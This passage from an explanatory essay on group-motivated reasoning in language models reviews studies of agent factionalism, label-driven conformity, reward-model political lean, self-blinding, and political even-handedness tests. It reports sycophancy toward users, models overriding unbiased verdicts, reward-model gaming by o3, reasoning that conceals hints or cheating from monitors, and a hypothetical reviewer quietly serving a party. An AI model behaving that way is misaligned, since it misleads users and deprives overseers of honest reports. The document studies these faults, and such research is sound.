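Companies increasingly combine models from several developers in one system, so an agent may have information about which family each other agent belongs to. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma et al., 2026) tested the effect of this information on groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five families, including Gemma and Qwen. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In the other, they voted to remove members,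 one at a time, until the group was small enough. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. The group succeeded or failed together, and no agent gained anything if its own family won.

The researchers used the messages and votes to find clusters of agents that tended to agree. They then scored how closely the clusters matched the model families, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The table shows the results for groups of nine agents, three from each family.

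| What the agents saw | Clusters compared with | Electing a leader | Removing members |
|---|---|---|---|
| No family names | True families | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True family names | True families | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | Announced families | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled family names | True families | 0.10 | 0.13 |

When the researchers gave every agent a false family name, the clusters mostly followed the false names, so the agents were responding to the labels rather than recognising models that wrote like them. Agents also formed clusters when the labels were meaningless colours, which means the clustering didn't depend on a family's reputation.

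Visible family names made cooperation harder. On average, groups that had them needed 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens (the units of text that models produce), and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

Del Giudice and colleagues call this behaviour factionalism, but it doesn't require attachment to a faction. The agents had to agree on a candidate and knew little about one another, so "vote for a Gemma" was an obvious suggestion for a Gemma agent to make. It would give the agents who saw themselves as Gemmas something to agree on. If the Qwen agents do the same, the group has two rival candidates. People who only wanted to finish the meeting could get stuck in the same way. A test of loyalty would need a case in which the agent can see a reason not to support its own model family, such as a plainly better candidate from another family.

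### From points to judgements

Most of these experiments measure how agents treat one another, not how they judge evidence. Like the boys in Tajfel's experiments, an agent can favour its group without believing anything false. A points-sharing task can test whether a label or a history changes an agent's choices, but not whether the agent would misread a table of crime figures in its group's favour.

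Del Giudice and colleagues came closer by adding questions with correct answers. Their agents discussed difficult science questions and elected a leader, whose answer became the group's. Groups of nine and twelve that could see family names answered correctly 9% and 11% less often than groups that couldn't. But the names could have caused this without making any agent misjudge a question, if the agents with the right answers lost the election.

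Soffer and colleagues measured individual judgements directly by testing 12 open models on nine sets of questions, some about the lengths of lines and others about science or logic. Each model saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer. Unlike in the similar-persona experiments, the models had no character to play. The table shows how often models abandoned their own answer for the group's wrong one, which was 13.3% of the time when the participants had no group labels.

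| How the prompt divided the participants | Wrong answer from own group | Wrong answer from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI systems and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

A meaningless colour therefore affected answers to factual questions, even though the models had no history with the other participants. The effect was mostly a reduction in copying from the other group. Copying rose by about 3 points when the wrong answer came from a model's own group and fell by about 9 when it came from the other. The corresponding changes for people in the 1990 experiment were 26 and 24 points. Human out-groups were again an exception, because the drop in copying from them was small and could be due to chance. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to defer to people, or that models already assume that unlabelled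 participants in a study are human.

Chen's account doesn't fully explain these results. Chen found that agents copy what they have seen others do, but in this study how much they copied depended on whom they were copying. This selectivity was also not very sensible, because models became more likely to follow their own group's wrong answer when one participant from the other group gave the correct one (21.4%, compared with 16.7% without the dissenter).

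The models may still have been trying to answer correctly. A prompt that mentions little besides Blue and Green implies that the colours matter, so a model might use them as a clue about whom to trust. Distrusting Green also made the models more accurate, because the participants' shared answer was always wrong. The experiment could show a motive only if Blue had something to gain from a particular answer.

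Most of the difference disappeared when Soffer and colleagues asked the models to work through the problem before answering. Copying fell to 6.7% without labels. It was 8.1% when the wrong answer came from a model's own group and 5.6% when it came from the other group, but neither rate differed reliably from 6.7%. Only the colours still had a small, statistically significant effect in both directions. By contrast, encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference to how much they relied on party cues. If the models had wanted Blue to be right, they could have used the extra reasoning to defend Blue's answer, but they mostly used it to find the correct one.

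## Can the bias be trained out or filtered out?

Thinking before answering helped the models in Soffer and colleagues' study because the questions had correct answers that the models could work out. Many political questions don't have such answers, and developers can't rely on users to ask for careful reasoning. Changing the training would be a more lasting remedy. For example, if a model learns to flatter because people approve of it, developers could reward it for telling the truth instead.

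### Rewarding truth

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tried this with reward models, which score answers during preference training. They first tested three public reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences. To measure political lean, they had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each pair giving a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic in a similar style. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

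The researchers then trained new reward models without any human preference data, starting from Pythia base models of three sizes. They used four collections of true and false statements: scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, answers to questions that language models tend to get wrong, and very obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models. Each reward model learned to score true statements above false ones. In 11 of the 12 combinations of collection and model size, the reward models favoured the left-leaning views. Larger models usually leaned further left.

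So taking human approval out of the reward did not make it politically neutral. Openly political items in the collections are unlikely to explain the lean, because Fulay and colleagues searched for them and removed what they found before training the 12 reward models. The items they found made up about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others, and included 35 questions about climate change.

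The models could also have learned something about style from the collections. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain "not" more often, a reward model that learns to give lower scores to statements with "not" will tend to score right-leaning statements lower too. To check this, the researchers used the same collections to train a very simple model that uses only short runs of words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the obvious facts, so style may well explain the lean there. On the other three collections, its lean had no clear relation to that of the larger models. However, a large model could pick up subtler features of style that a simple one would miss.

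Alternatively, the lean may already have been in the base models. Ceron and colleagues counted about two and a half left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in Pythia's pretraining text. A model trained on that text might associate left-leaning views with the kind of text that is usually accurate, and training for truth would then bring out that association. But Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models leaned further right than the assistants made from them. A useful test would be to swap the labels so that falsehoods earned the higher score. If the left-leaning scores stayed the same, they would have little to do with truth.

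The statements themselves may also be partly responsible. GPT-3.5 wrote both sides, and it may have given one side better arguments or fewer false claims. For example, a right-leaning statement about climate might deny that people are warming the planet, and a reward model would be right to mark it down. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the lean isn't largest on the topics where facts matter most. According to the researchers' statistical model, the truth-trained reward models favoured the left by 0.23 points on labour unions but only 0.07 on climate change. They favoured the right by 0.15 points on the death penalty and 0.03 on taxes, even though whether unions are a good thing is no more a matter of fact than whether taxes are too high.

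These results all concern slant, because the reward models scored isolated statements, with no user to please and no evidence to weigh. Truth training might work better against reasoning that changes with the group, at least on tasks that have a correct answer, such as the handgun table. A reward model trained on science questions would have to extrapolate to judge whether a study was careful, and Fulay and colleagues' results suggest that its judgments might be slanted.

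### Hiding the group

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and remove the information its bias depends on. Lei and colleagues told the model to be objective regardless of who was speaking, and this identity-blind instruction reduced its preference for similar peers. But telling a model to disregard information may not have the same effect as withholding it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) measured the difference in Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1.

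Their first experiment was about race and gender. The models made 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, and a ninth that mentioned neither. The researchers recorded the log odds of "yes" for each version, so they could measure how far the personal details moved each decision. Nobody can do this with a human judge, because a person who has read those details can't go back and decide without knowing them.

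The table shows the average distance between a model's answer and the answer it gave when the details were missing.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a version without them, after seeing the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

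A distance of 1.34 can raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 79% or lower it to 21%. Every instruction increased the distance.

Yet the instructions did reduce some of the differences between groups, and the last one left no measurable difference by race or gender. Both results are possible because a model can treat all groups alike and still decide differently from how it would have decided blind. When the prompt told them to ignore race and gender, both models became more likely to say yes overall. Instructions could also reverse a bias. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men of every race by default, but favoured women when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender.

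The successful method let the model consult a fresh copy of itself. The copy received the scenario without the personal details and answered yes or no. The original model then gave its own answer, usually following the copy's. Its answers were closer to the blind ones than when it had no instruction, and they showed no significant bias for or against any group.

The models were less reliable when they had to do this themselves. When given a tool for calling a copy of itself and told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool 30% of the time, and GPT-4.1 used it 24% of the time. Both sometimes sent the copy a description that still included "he" or "she".

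### When the user is one of the parties

A second experiment comes closer to group-motivated reasoning because it keeps the evidence fixed and changes only which side is the user's. Christian and Mazor built 60 disputes between two people, such as roommates who disagree about when to wash the dishes. The model always read both people's accounts of the same facts, one labelled as the user's side and the other as "their side", and chose between them. The researchers then swapped the labels and varied the order.

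Swapping the labels moved the log odds towards the user's side by an average of 16.10 in Qwen and 9.34 in GPT-4.1. For GPT-4.1, this means the odds of siding with a person were more than 11,000 times higher when that person was the user. The effect of the label is clear, though the odds may be more extreme than in an ordinary conversation because the models had to choose a side in one word.

Instructions again worked poorly. Qwen's bias stayed above 11 with every prompt. GPT-4.1's usually fell to between 2.5 and 6.6, but telling it not to be sycophantic gave it a bias of 5.94 against the user. A developer who tested only for flattery would have counted that as a success.

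The researchers then gave each model the verdict of a copy of itself that had seen the parties labelled with names such as "Person D" and "Person Q". This reduced the bias much more than any instruction did, but some remained. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they had been given an unbiased answer and overrode it.

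That conclusion is stronger than the evidence requires. The word "my" still biased the model towards the user, and the copy's verdict also influenced it. The model would follow the verdict more often when it favoured the user, whether or not the model represented the fact that it was being unfair. Similarly, a juror who finds a friend's story convincing might discount an independent report that contradicts it and sincerely think the report was wrong.

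Blinding also works only if somebody can remove the clues about who is asking. Deleting "I'm a Republican" is easy, but a question about which rifle to buy before a ban takes effect also reveals a good deal about the person asking. Hiding that a question was asked in Chinese requires translating it. And the blind copy has the same weights as the original, so blinding can close the gap between groups but leaves the average slant unchanged. If a model misreads every table that counts against handgun bans, it will misread them just as badly without clues about the user.

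### Training for even-handedness

AI companies also train their models directly on how to discuss politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that rewards answers for matching written character traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could tell whether the model is conservative or liberal. Anthropic also instructs Claude, through a system prompt that precedes each conversation, to give balanced information and avoid unsolicited opinions.

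A model trained to be even-handed could learn to weigh evidence fairly, or it could learn only to write in a neutral tone and keep weighing evidence as before. Whether developers notice the difference depends on how they test for it.

Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair takes opposite political sides, such as requests for essays in favour of each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, and separately records whether they mention opposing views and whether the tested model refused. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The scores partly reflect system prompts rather than training, because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their companies' prompts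 and ran Gemini and GPT-5 with none.

GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time when it graded the same answers, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. But graders can agree without measuring the right thing. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked.

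Newer models score higher still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes it as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. In October, Anthropic reported a score of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site. The site also gave 36 pairs of mirror-image requests to Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a judge model from another company rated them even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. These results are consistent with a high score but can't confirm 99%, since a model that was even-handed only 92% of the time would still pass all 36 pairs about one time in twenty.

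### What an even-handed model could still get wrong

A test like Anthropic's could miss group-motivated reasoning if the model did it equally for both sides. Suppose one user asks a model to argue from the handgun table that bans work, and another asks it to argue that they fail. The model might tell the first user that crime fell in 223 cities with a ban and rose in only 75, and give the second user the percentages, writing three confident paragraphs for each. A grader that compares depth and strength of evidence might well pass the pair, although the first answer is based on a misreading of the table. A model that told both users that the table counts against bans would be more accurate, but it might score worse because it would have helped only one of them.

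Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate, but the test doesn't score accuracy separately. It does count how many answers mention opposing views, which would identify some one-sided ones. But even Claude Opus 4.1, which mentioned them most often, did so in only 46% of its answers, and someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the other side's case in it.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test better suited to catching a model that echoes its user. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. Another model grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing to engage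 without good reason. A model that flattered liberals and conservatives equally would therefore be graded as biased in its answers to both.

OpenAI found little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount on charged ones, especially charged liberal questions. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than earlier models', the worst of which was o3 at 0.138. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias, partly because few people ask politically slanted questions.

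But the five versions of a topic are different questions. On immigration, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version is about why the country doesn't use the military. Good answers to these two questions would contain different facts, so when a model's answers change, it is hard to tell whether the model is weighing evidence differently or just answering what it was asked. To detect group-motivated reasoning, a developer would have to give the model the same evidence and the same question, change only the group at stake, and check the answers against a correct reading of the evidence.

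According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. Hall suggests that companies could measure these perceptions and adjust their models accordingly.

This might reduce a slant that half the country dislikes, but it would also mean training the model for human approval again. If users judge only their own conversations, a model that interprets the evidence the way each partisan wants might seem fair to all of them. Asking people to judge answers written for the other side would make it harder for such a model to seem fair.

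Penalising visible signs of a fault can also teach a model to hide it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, but the share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Similarly, a model penalised for partisan language might call an unwelcome study "preliminary" instead of "propaganda" but give it no more weight.

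### Changing the incentive or changing the model

Paying participants for accuracy changes what they stand to gain when they judge a claim. Some of the partisan difference disappears within minutes, although they still read the same newspapers and have the same friends.

Paying people for correct answers has no direct equivalent for a finished model. If a prompt offers the model $1.50 for a correct answer, the offer is only text, and no reward follows. The offer might still improve the answer, since people often write more carefully when money is at stake and a model could have learned that pattern. But it would work as a persona does, by changing the kind of text the model is continuing.

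The late version of o3 in Højmark and colleagues' experiments is a partial exception. Its behavior depended on what it believed a grader rewarded, so telling such a model that the grader rewards accuracy might work somewhat like paying people to be accurate. But it would also give the model a reason to find out what the grader counts as accurate, and a partisan grader could then reintroduce the bias.

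In most models, any bias learned in training is in the weights, so a developer has to change the weights to remove it from the model. Removing sentences that praised "us" or attacked "them" from partisan tweets worked in Hu and colleagues' experiment because they did it before training. A developer who finds the bias afterwards has to retrain the model from the start or train it further, which may only hide the bias. But a successful correction applies to every later conversation, whereas the effect of paying people may end when the payments stop.

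Changing the prompt is quicker and cheaper than training, but the new prompt has to be included every time, and Christian and Mazor's results show that it can easily overcorrect. Their more successful remedy, having the model ask a copy of itself that hasn't seen the biasing information, isn't available to people. The woman at the shooting club can promise to ignore the answer she knows her friends want, but she can't ask a copy of herself who has never heard of the club.

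## What would it take for a model to have a group motive?

A developer can remove a model's partisan bias by correcting it directly if the bias is only a habit, but this may achieve little if the bias comes from a group motive, because the model would find another way to help its group. The earlier definition of a group motive covers what an agent pursues and not what it feels, so researchers can test for one without settling whether models are conscious.

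Suppose a journal uses a model to review a sound study, which found that a handgun ban didn't work. The model scores the study 7 out of 10, but only 4 when the prompt adds that the model belongs to the Harbour Party, which introduced the ban. The model can't be repeating what it has read about Harbour Party members, because the party was invented for this example. But it has read plenty about partisans in general, so it may have lowered the score by imitating them.

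### Testing the reviewer

A motive should persist when acting on it means losing something else the model works for. Researchers would first have to find something the model works for when no party is involved, since taking away points it doesn't pursue wouldn't test the motive. Suppose the model reliably does extra work to finish its queue of reviews, and the journal ends the session if a score is more than two points away from an expert panel's. If the model immediately goes back to giving a 7, that counts against a motive, or at least shows that the motive is weaker than the tendency to finish the queue.

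An agent with a motive should also find new means when someone blocks the old ones. Suppose a program takes over the scoring, but the reviewer still writes the summary and decides where in the issue the study appears. If the reviewer writes a fair summary and puts the study on page one, its earlier low score was probably just a habit. But a habit of sneering could also affect the summary, so the most informative tests are those in which the reviewer can help its group by doing something that looks disloyal. Suppose the reviewer does the scoring again, and the journal sends every study that scores 9 or more to a slow audit, which would delay publication until after an election. A loyal reviewer should now give the study at least a 9, while one that has only learned how partisans talk about unwelcome evidence will still give it a 4. Researchers should check that the model understands the audit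 rule, because a loyal reviewer that missed it would also give a 4.

The reviewer's behaviour should depend on what is at stake for the party. If the Harbour Party has disbanded, or has repealed the ban and begun to campaign against it, a reviewer that still gives the study a 4 isn't responding to the party's interests. This test also helps to rule out prior beliefs, the main alternative explanation to motives in the human experiments. Whether handgun bans work doesn't depend on the date of an election, so a reviewer influenced only by its prior beliefs should give the same score the day before the vote and the day after.

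Finally, a motive should persist when the prompt changes but the group membership stays the same, as with new wording or a request to be objective. If the bias shrinks after such a change, as it did when Lei and colleagues gave GPT-4o their identity-blind instruction, that is evidence against a motive. Removing the membership from the prompt is less informative, because a person who had never joined a party wouldn't be loyal to it either.

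A stricter version of this test checks whether a preference shows up in text that the model isn't writing as itself. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes such a test at Anthropic, for a preference unrelated to groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message that broke off just before the result of a coin flip. On heads, the model would calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice. On tails, it would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The model showed the same tendency across 50 versions with different tasks, while its base model typically gave each result a chance of about 50%.

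In the reviewer's case, researchers could cut off a news report just before it reveals whether a second study confirmed the first. But a model could predict good news for a party without working for that party, so the prediction would mean little without the other results.

### Playing a partisan

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, would say that the reviewer is playing a character with motives, the party member described in its prompt. Their best argument uses the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model makes up each answer to fit the previous ones. If the user asks the model to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, because it never had one in mind. Similarly, the reviewer might explain its 4 by loyalty to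 the party in one reply, and by high standards for evidence when the user regenerates it. If nothing in the model had settled which of these was the motive, there would be no real motive to reveal, just as there was no real object to reveal in the game.

Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models and say it is unclear how well their account applies after further training. They also note that an agent could commit to an object by writing it down in a hidden monologue. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, which might commit them to a motive in the same way.

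Marks and colleagues extend the account to assistants. On their view, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it makes sense to attribute goals to this character even if the underlying network has none, much as readers discuss what a character in a novel wants. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) explains that on the role-play view such attributions are true only within a fiction, just as it is true in the stories that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street.

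Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the characters account for everything an assistant does. At one extreme, the network might have alien goals and use the Assistant character to hide them. At the other, it might be as neutral as a computer's operating system. In between, it might have a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged could learn to switch to whichever character holds their attention, although none of the characters wants to keep users engaged.

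The reviewer could work like this too. It might play a strict methodologist when a study embarrasses the Harbour Party and a lenient one when a study helps it. Both characters would be honest, and neither would mention the party in its reasoning, but the switching would serve the party. Asking the reviewer about its loyalties would reveal nothing. Changing whether a study helps or hurts the party could still expose the pattern, because it would change which character the reviewer played.

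The best reply to the role-play view is that a pretend loyalist can still bury a study, so the pretence makes little difference to the journal. Shanahan and colleagues accept that once a role has real effects, the distinction between pretending to act for oneself and really doing so "starts to look a little moot". *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) likewise grants that in some narrow contexts there is little difference between role play and authenticity.

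The comparison with acting also has a weakness. An actor playing a traitor counts as pretending because the actor has other wishes that the role doesn't express. Shanahan and colleagues say that a dialogue agent is "role-play all the way down", which leaves no real wishes to contrast with the pretended ones. Still, their view usefully predicts that the loyalty should disappear when the script changes. If it survived every rewording and every request to stop, calling it a role would explain very little.

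### Doing the job of a motive

On the functional view, whatever plays the role of a motive is a motive. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called it taking the "intentional stance" when we predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes his view that any system whose behaviour can be predicted well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". By the same reasoning, such a system would also have desires.

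One argument for this view is that people already attribute motives to one another this way. The friends of the woman at the shooting club can't see her wish to belong, but they infer it from what she says at the bar and what she keeps quiet about. Similarly, if the reviewer praises a study in order to delay it, and loses interest when the party disbands, then "it wants the Harbour Party to win" predicts both behaviours. Someone who explains them by separate habits has to add a new habit after seeing each behaviour.

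Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), see some support for this approach in coding agents, which break a goal into steps, test their work and try something else when a plan fails. But they consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a slight change in wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. This complicates testing the reviewer, because the model might take "the Harbour Party will lose if this study appears" as such an instruction.

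Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another cares only about poetry. The reviewer might then have a genuine group motive that lasts for one conversation. Or perhaps the unstable behaviour comes from a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The model would still have a motive, but not a group motive, because the reviewer would be serving whoever wrote the prompt. To tell the two apart, the editor could mention that they personally hope to publish the study. A reviewer that wants to please the editor should then raise its score, while one that wants to help the party shouldn't.

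Goldstein and Levinstein also worry that an agent's goals come from the user's instructions, not from the agent. The journal assigned the reviewer a party but didn't ask it to help that party win the election, so any such help would go beyond the journal's instructions. People don't choose their first loyalties either, yet a child of two party activists can grow up really wanting the party to win.

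In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids part of this dispute by describing the models people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if we can sensibly interpret its behaviour as showing a desire, whether or not the desire is real. A developer deciding how to correct the reviewer would have reason to worry even if it had only a quasi-desire to help the Harbour Party.

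### Nothing but learned patterns

The deflationary view is that models have only learned regularities. *AI and World Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance as an instinct that people apply to anything that can hold a conversation, and denies that a language model contains any beliefs or feelings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain kinds of intentions to have literal meaning, and that models can't plausibly have these intentions. If they are right, a model that writes "I support the Harbour Party" hasn't expressed support for the party.

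The best argument for deflation is that the training text already contains loyalists who behave in all the ways the tests measure. Novels and political memoirs are full of people who ruin themselves for a party or praise a rival to trap him. A model that continues such text well could pass every test even if only the people in the books or their writers ever had motives. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) sets out a related idea called bibliotechnism, on which models are cultural technologies like photocopiers or printing presses, and even their new sentences inherit their meaning from human ones.

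But Lederman and Mahowald raise a difficulty. A model can coin a name for something new, and no earlier text could have given that name its meaning. They point out that anyone who accepts the functional view has a simple solution, which is that the model has attitudes of its own, in a sense that requires neither consciousness nor intelligence. Researchers could look for a similar difficulty about loyalty by inventing rules so odd that nobody has written about how to be loyal under them. If the reviewer still found the move that helped the Harbour Party, copying would be a poor explanation.

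A model can also learn more than surface patterns by predicting text. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers could work out from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model did equally well on games that began with an opening move left out of its training.

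Keeping track of a board is not the same as wanting to win, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have desires. But the objection that models have "only learned regularities" is weaker than it sounds, because the shooting-club member's wish to belong presumably also consists of patterns her brain has learned, and nobody concludes from this that she lacks the wish.

### Reasons for an answer already chosen

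Machine-learning papers often use "motivated reasoning" to mean a model rationalizing an answer that is already fixed, which involves no group. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* (2025) studied this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small assistant, using multiple-choice exam questions with a hint that favoured one option. Sometimes the model switched to that option and wrote reasoning to support it without mentioning the hint. Early in the reasoning, probes trained on the model's internal activity could predict whether it would follow the hint. At the end, probes could identify the hinted option and detect whether the answer had depended on the hint.

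*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) is a fuller study of three small models. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an earlier reply attributed to the model itself, or a tag marking the "correct choice". Before a model wrote any reasoning, probes predicted whether it would switch to the hinted answer with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Among cases where the model gave the hinted answer, the probes were about as informative as another language model that read the finished reasoning.

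In one test on Qwen3-8B, a probe recovered the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, at close to the chance rate of 25% in the middle, and 95% of the time near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its final answer.

These studies are good evidence of rationalization, because the written reasoning left out something that had changed the answer. But no group gained anything if the model chose option B, so the studies aren't evidence of a group motive. Mirtaheri and Belkin label a case as motivated if the model switches to the hinted answer, so a student who sensibly deferred to an expert without saying so would also count as motivated. The most effective hint was the model's own earlier reply, but in that condition the prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning, which is close to asking it to defend the answer.

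A probe of this kind might show that the journal's reviewer had settled on a 4 before discussing the study's methods, but it wouldn't show why. The reviewer might have settled early out of loyalty, because of a prior belief about handgun bans, or because partisans in its training text dismiss such studies. A reviewer with a group motive might also start undecided and judge each detail of the study a little too harshly.

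### Inherited taboos

According to one claim on an online forum, models trained on ideological text inherit its taboos, so a model can follow an argument to an unwelcome conclusion, state it, and then carry on as if it hadn't. This is stranger than rationalizing, in which the model at least argues for its conclusion. For example, official American advice is to cook chicken to 165°F, although a lower temperature kills as many bacteria if the cook holds it for longer. ChatGPT could do the calculation, but its later replies kept drifting back towards the official figure. The proposed explanation is a moral story in the training text, which treats the rule as simply a fact and anyone who breaks it as at fault.

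It then applies the same idea to people. Psychologists often picture motivated reasoners as building a defence of a cherished belief. But people also nod along, say "good point", and talk the next day as if the conversation never happened. If a model with no belief to protect does the same, perhaps many people aren't protecting anything either, and have only absorbed a way of reasoning that leaves the conclusion out.

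The evidence about models is a handful of informal conversations, and it has more ordinary explanations. Developers may well train assistants to be cautious about food safety. Cooks also write "165°F" far more often than any other figure for chicken, so a model might return to it simply because it is familiar. A fair test would need a control like Kahan and colleagues' skin cream, with an equally unfamiliar conclusion that offends nobody. If the model abandoned that conclusion just as quickly, the taboo would not explain its behavior.

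The claim about people is more plausible, because many people probably do absorb their group's reasoning without wanting anything from it. The man who got his view of handgun bans from his newspaper might concede every point in favour of a ban at dinner and repeat the paper's line at breakfast. The woman at the shooting club might do the same to keep her friends, so finding this lapse in a model doesn't help us estimate how many people are like each of them. But if the club came to support the ban, the argument for it should suddenly become easy for her to remember, but not for him.

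A taboo also has to start somewhere. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 50 shun anyone who doubts the party line, another 100 bend their reasoning to stay on good terms with those 50, and the other 850 pick up the resulting way of talking. A survey would show group-motivated reasoning in almost everybody, though at most 150 people would have a group motive. Without those 150, the others would not have picked up this way of talking unless an honest mistake had started it. A model trained on the town's letters and newspapers would learn from all 1,000 people, and after pretraining it would most resemble the 850.
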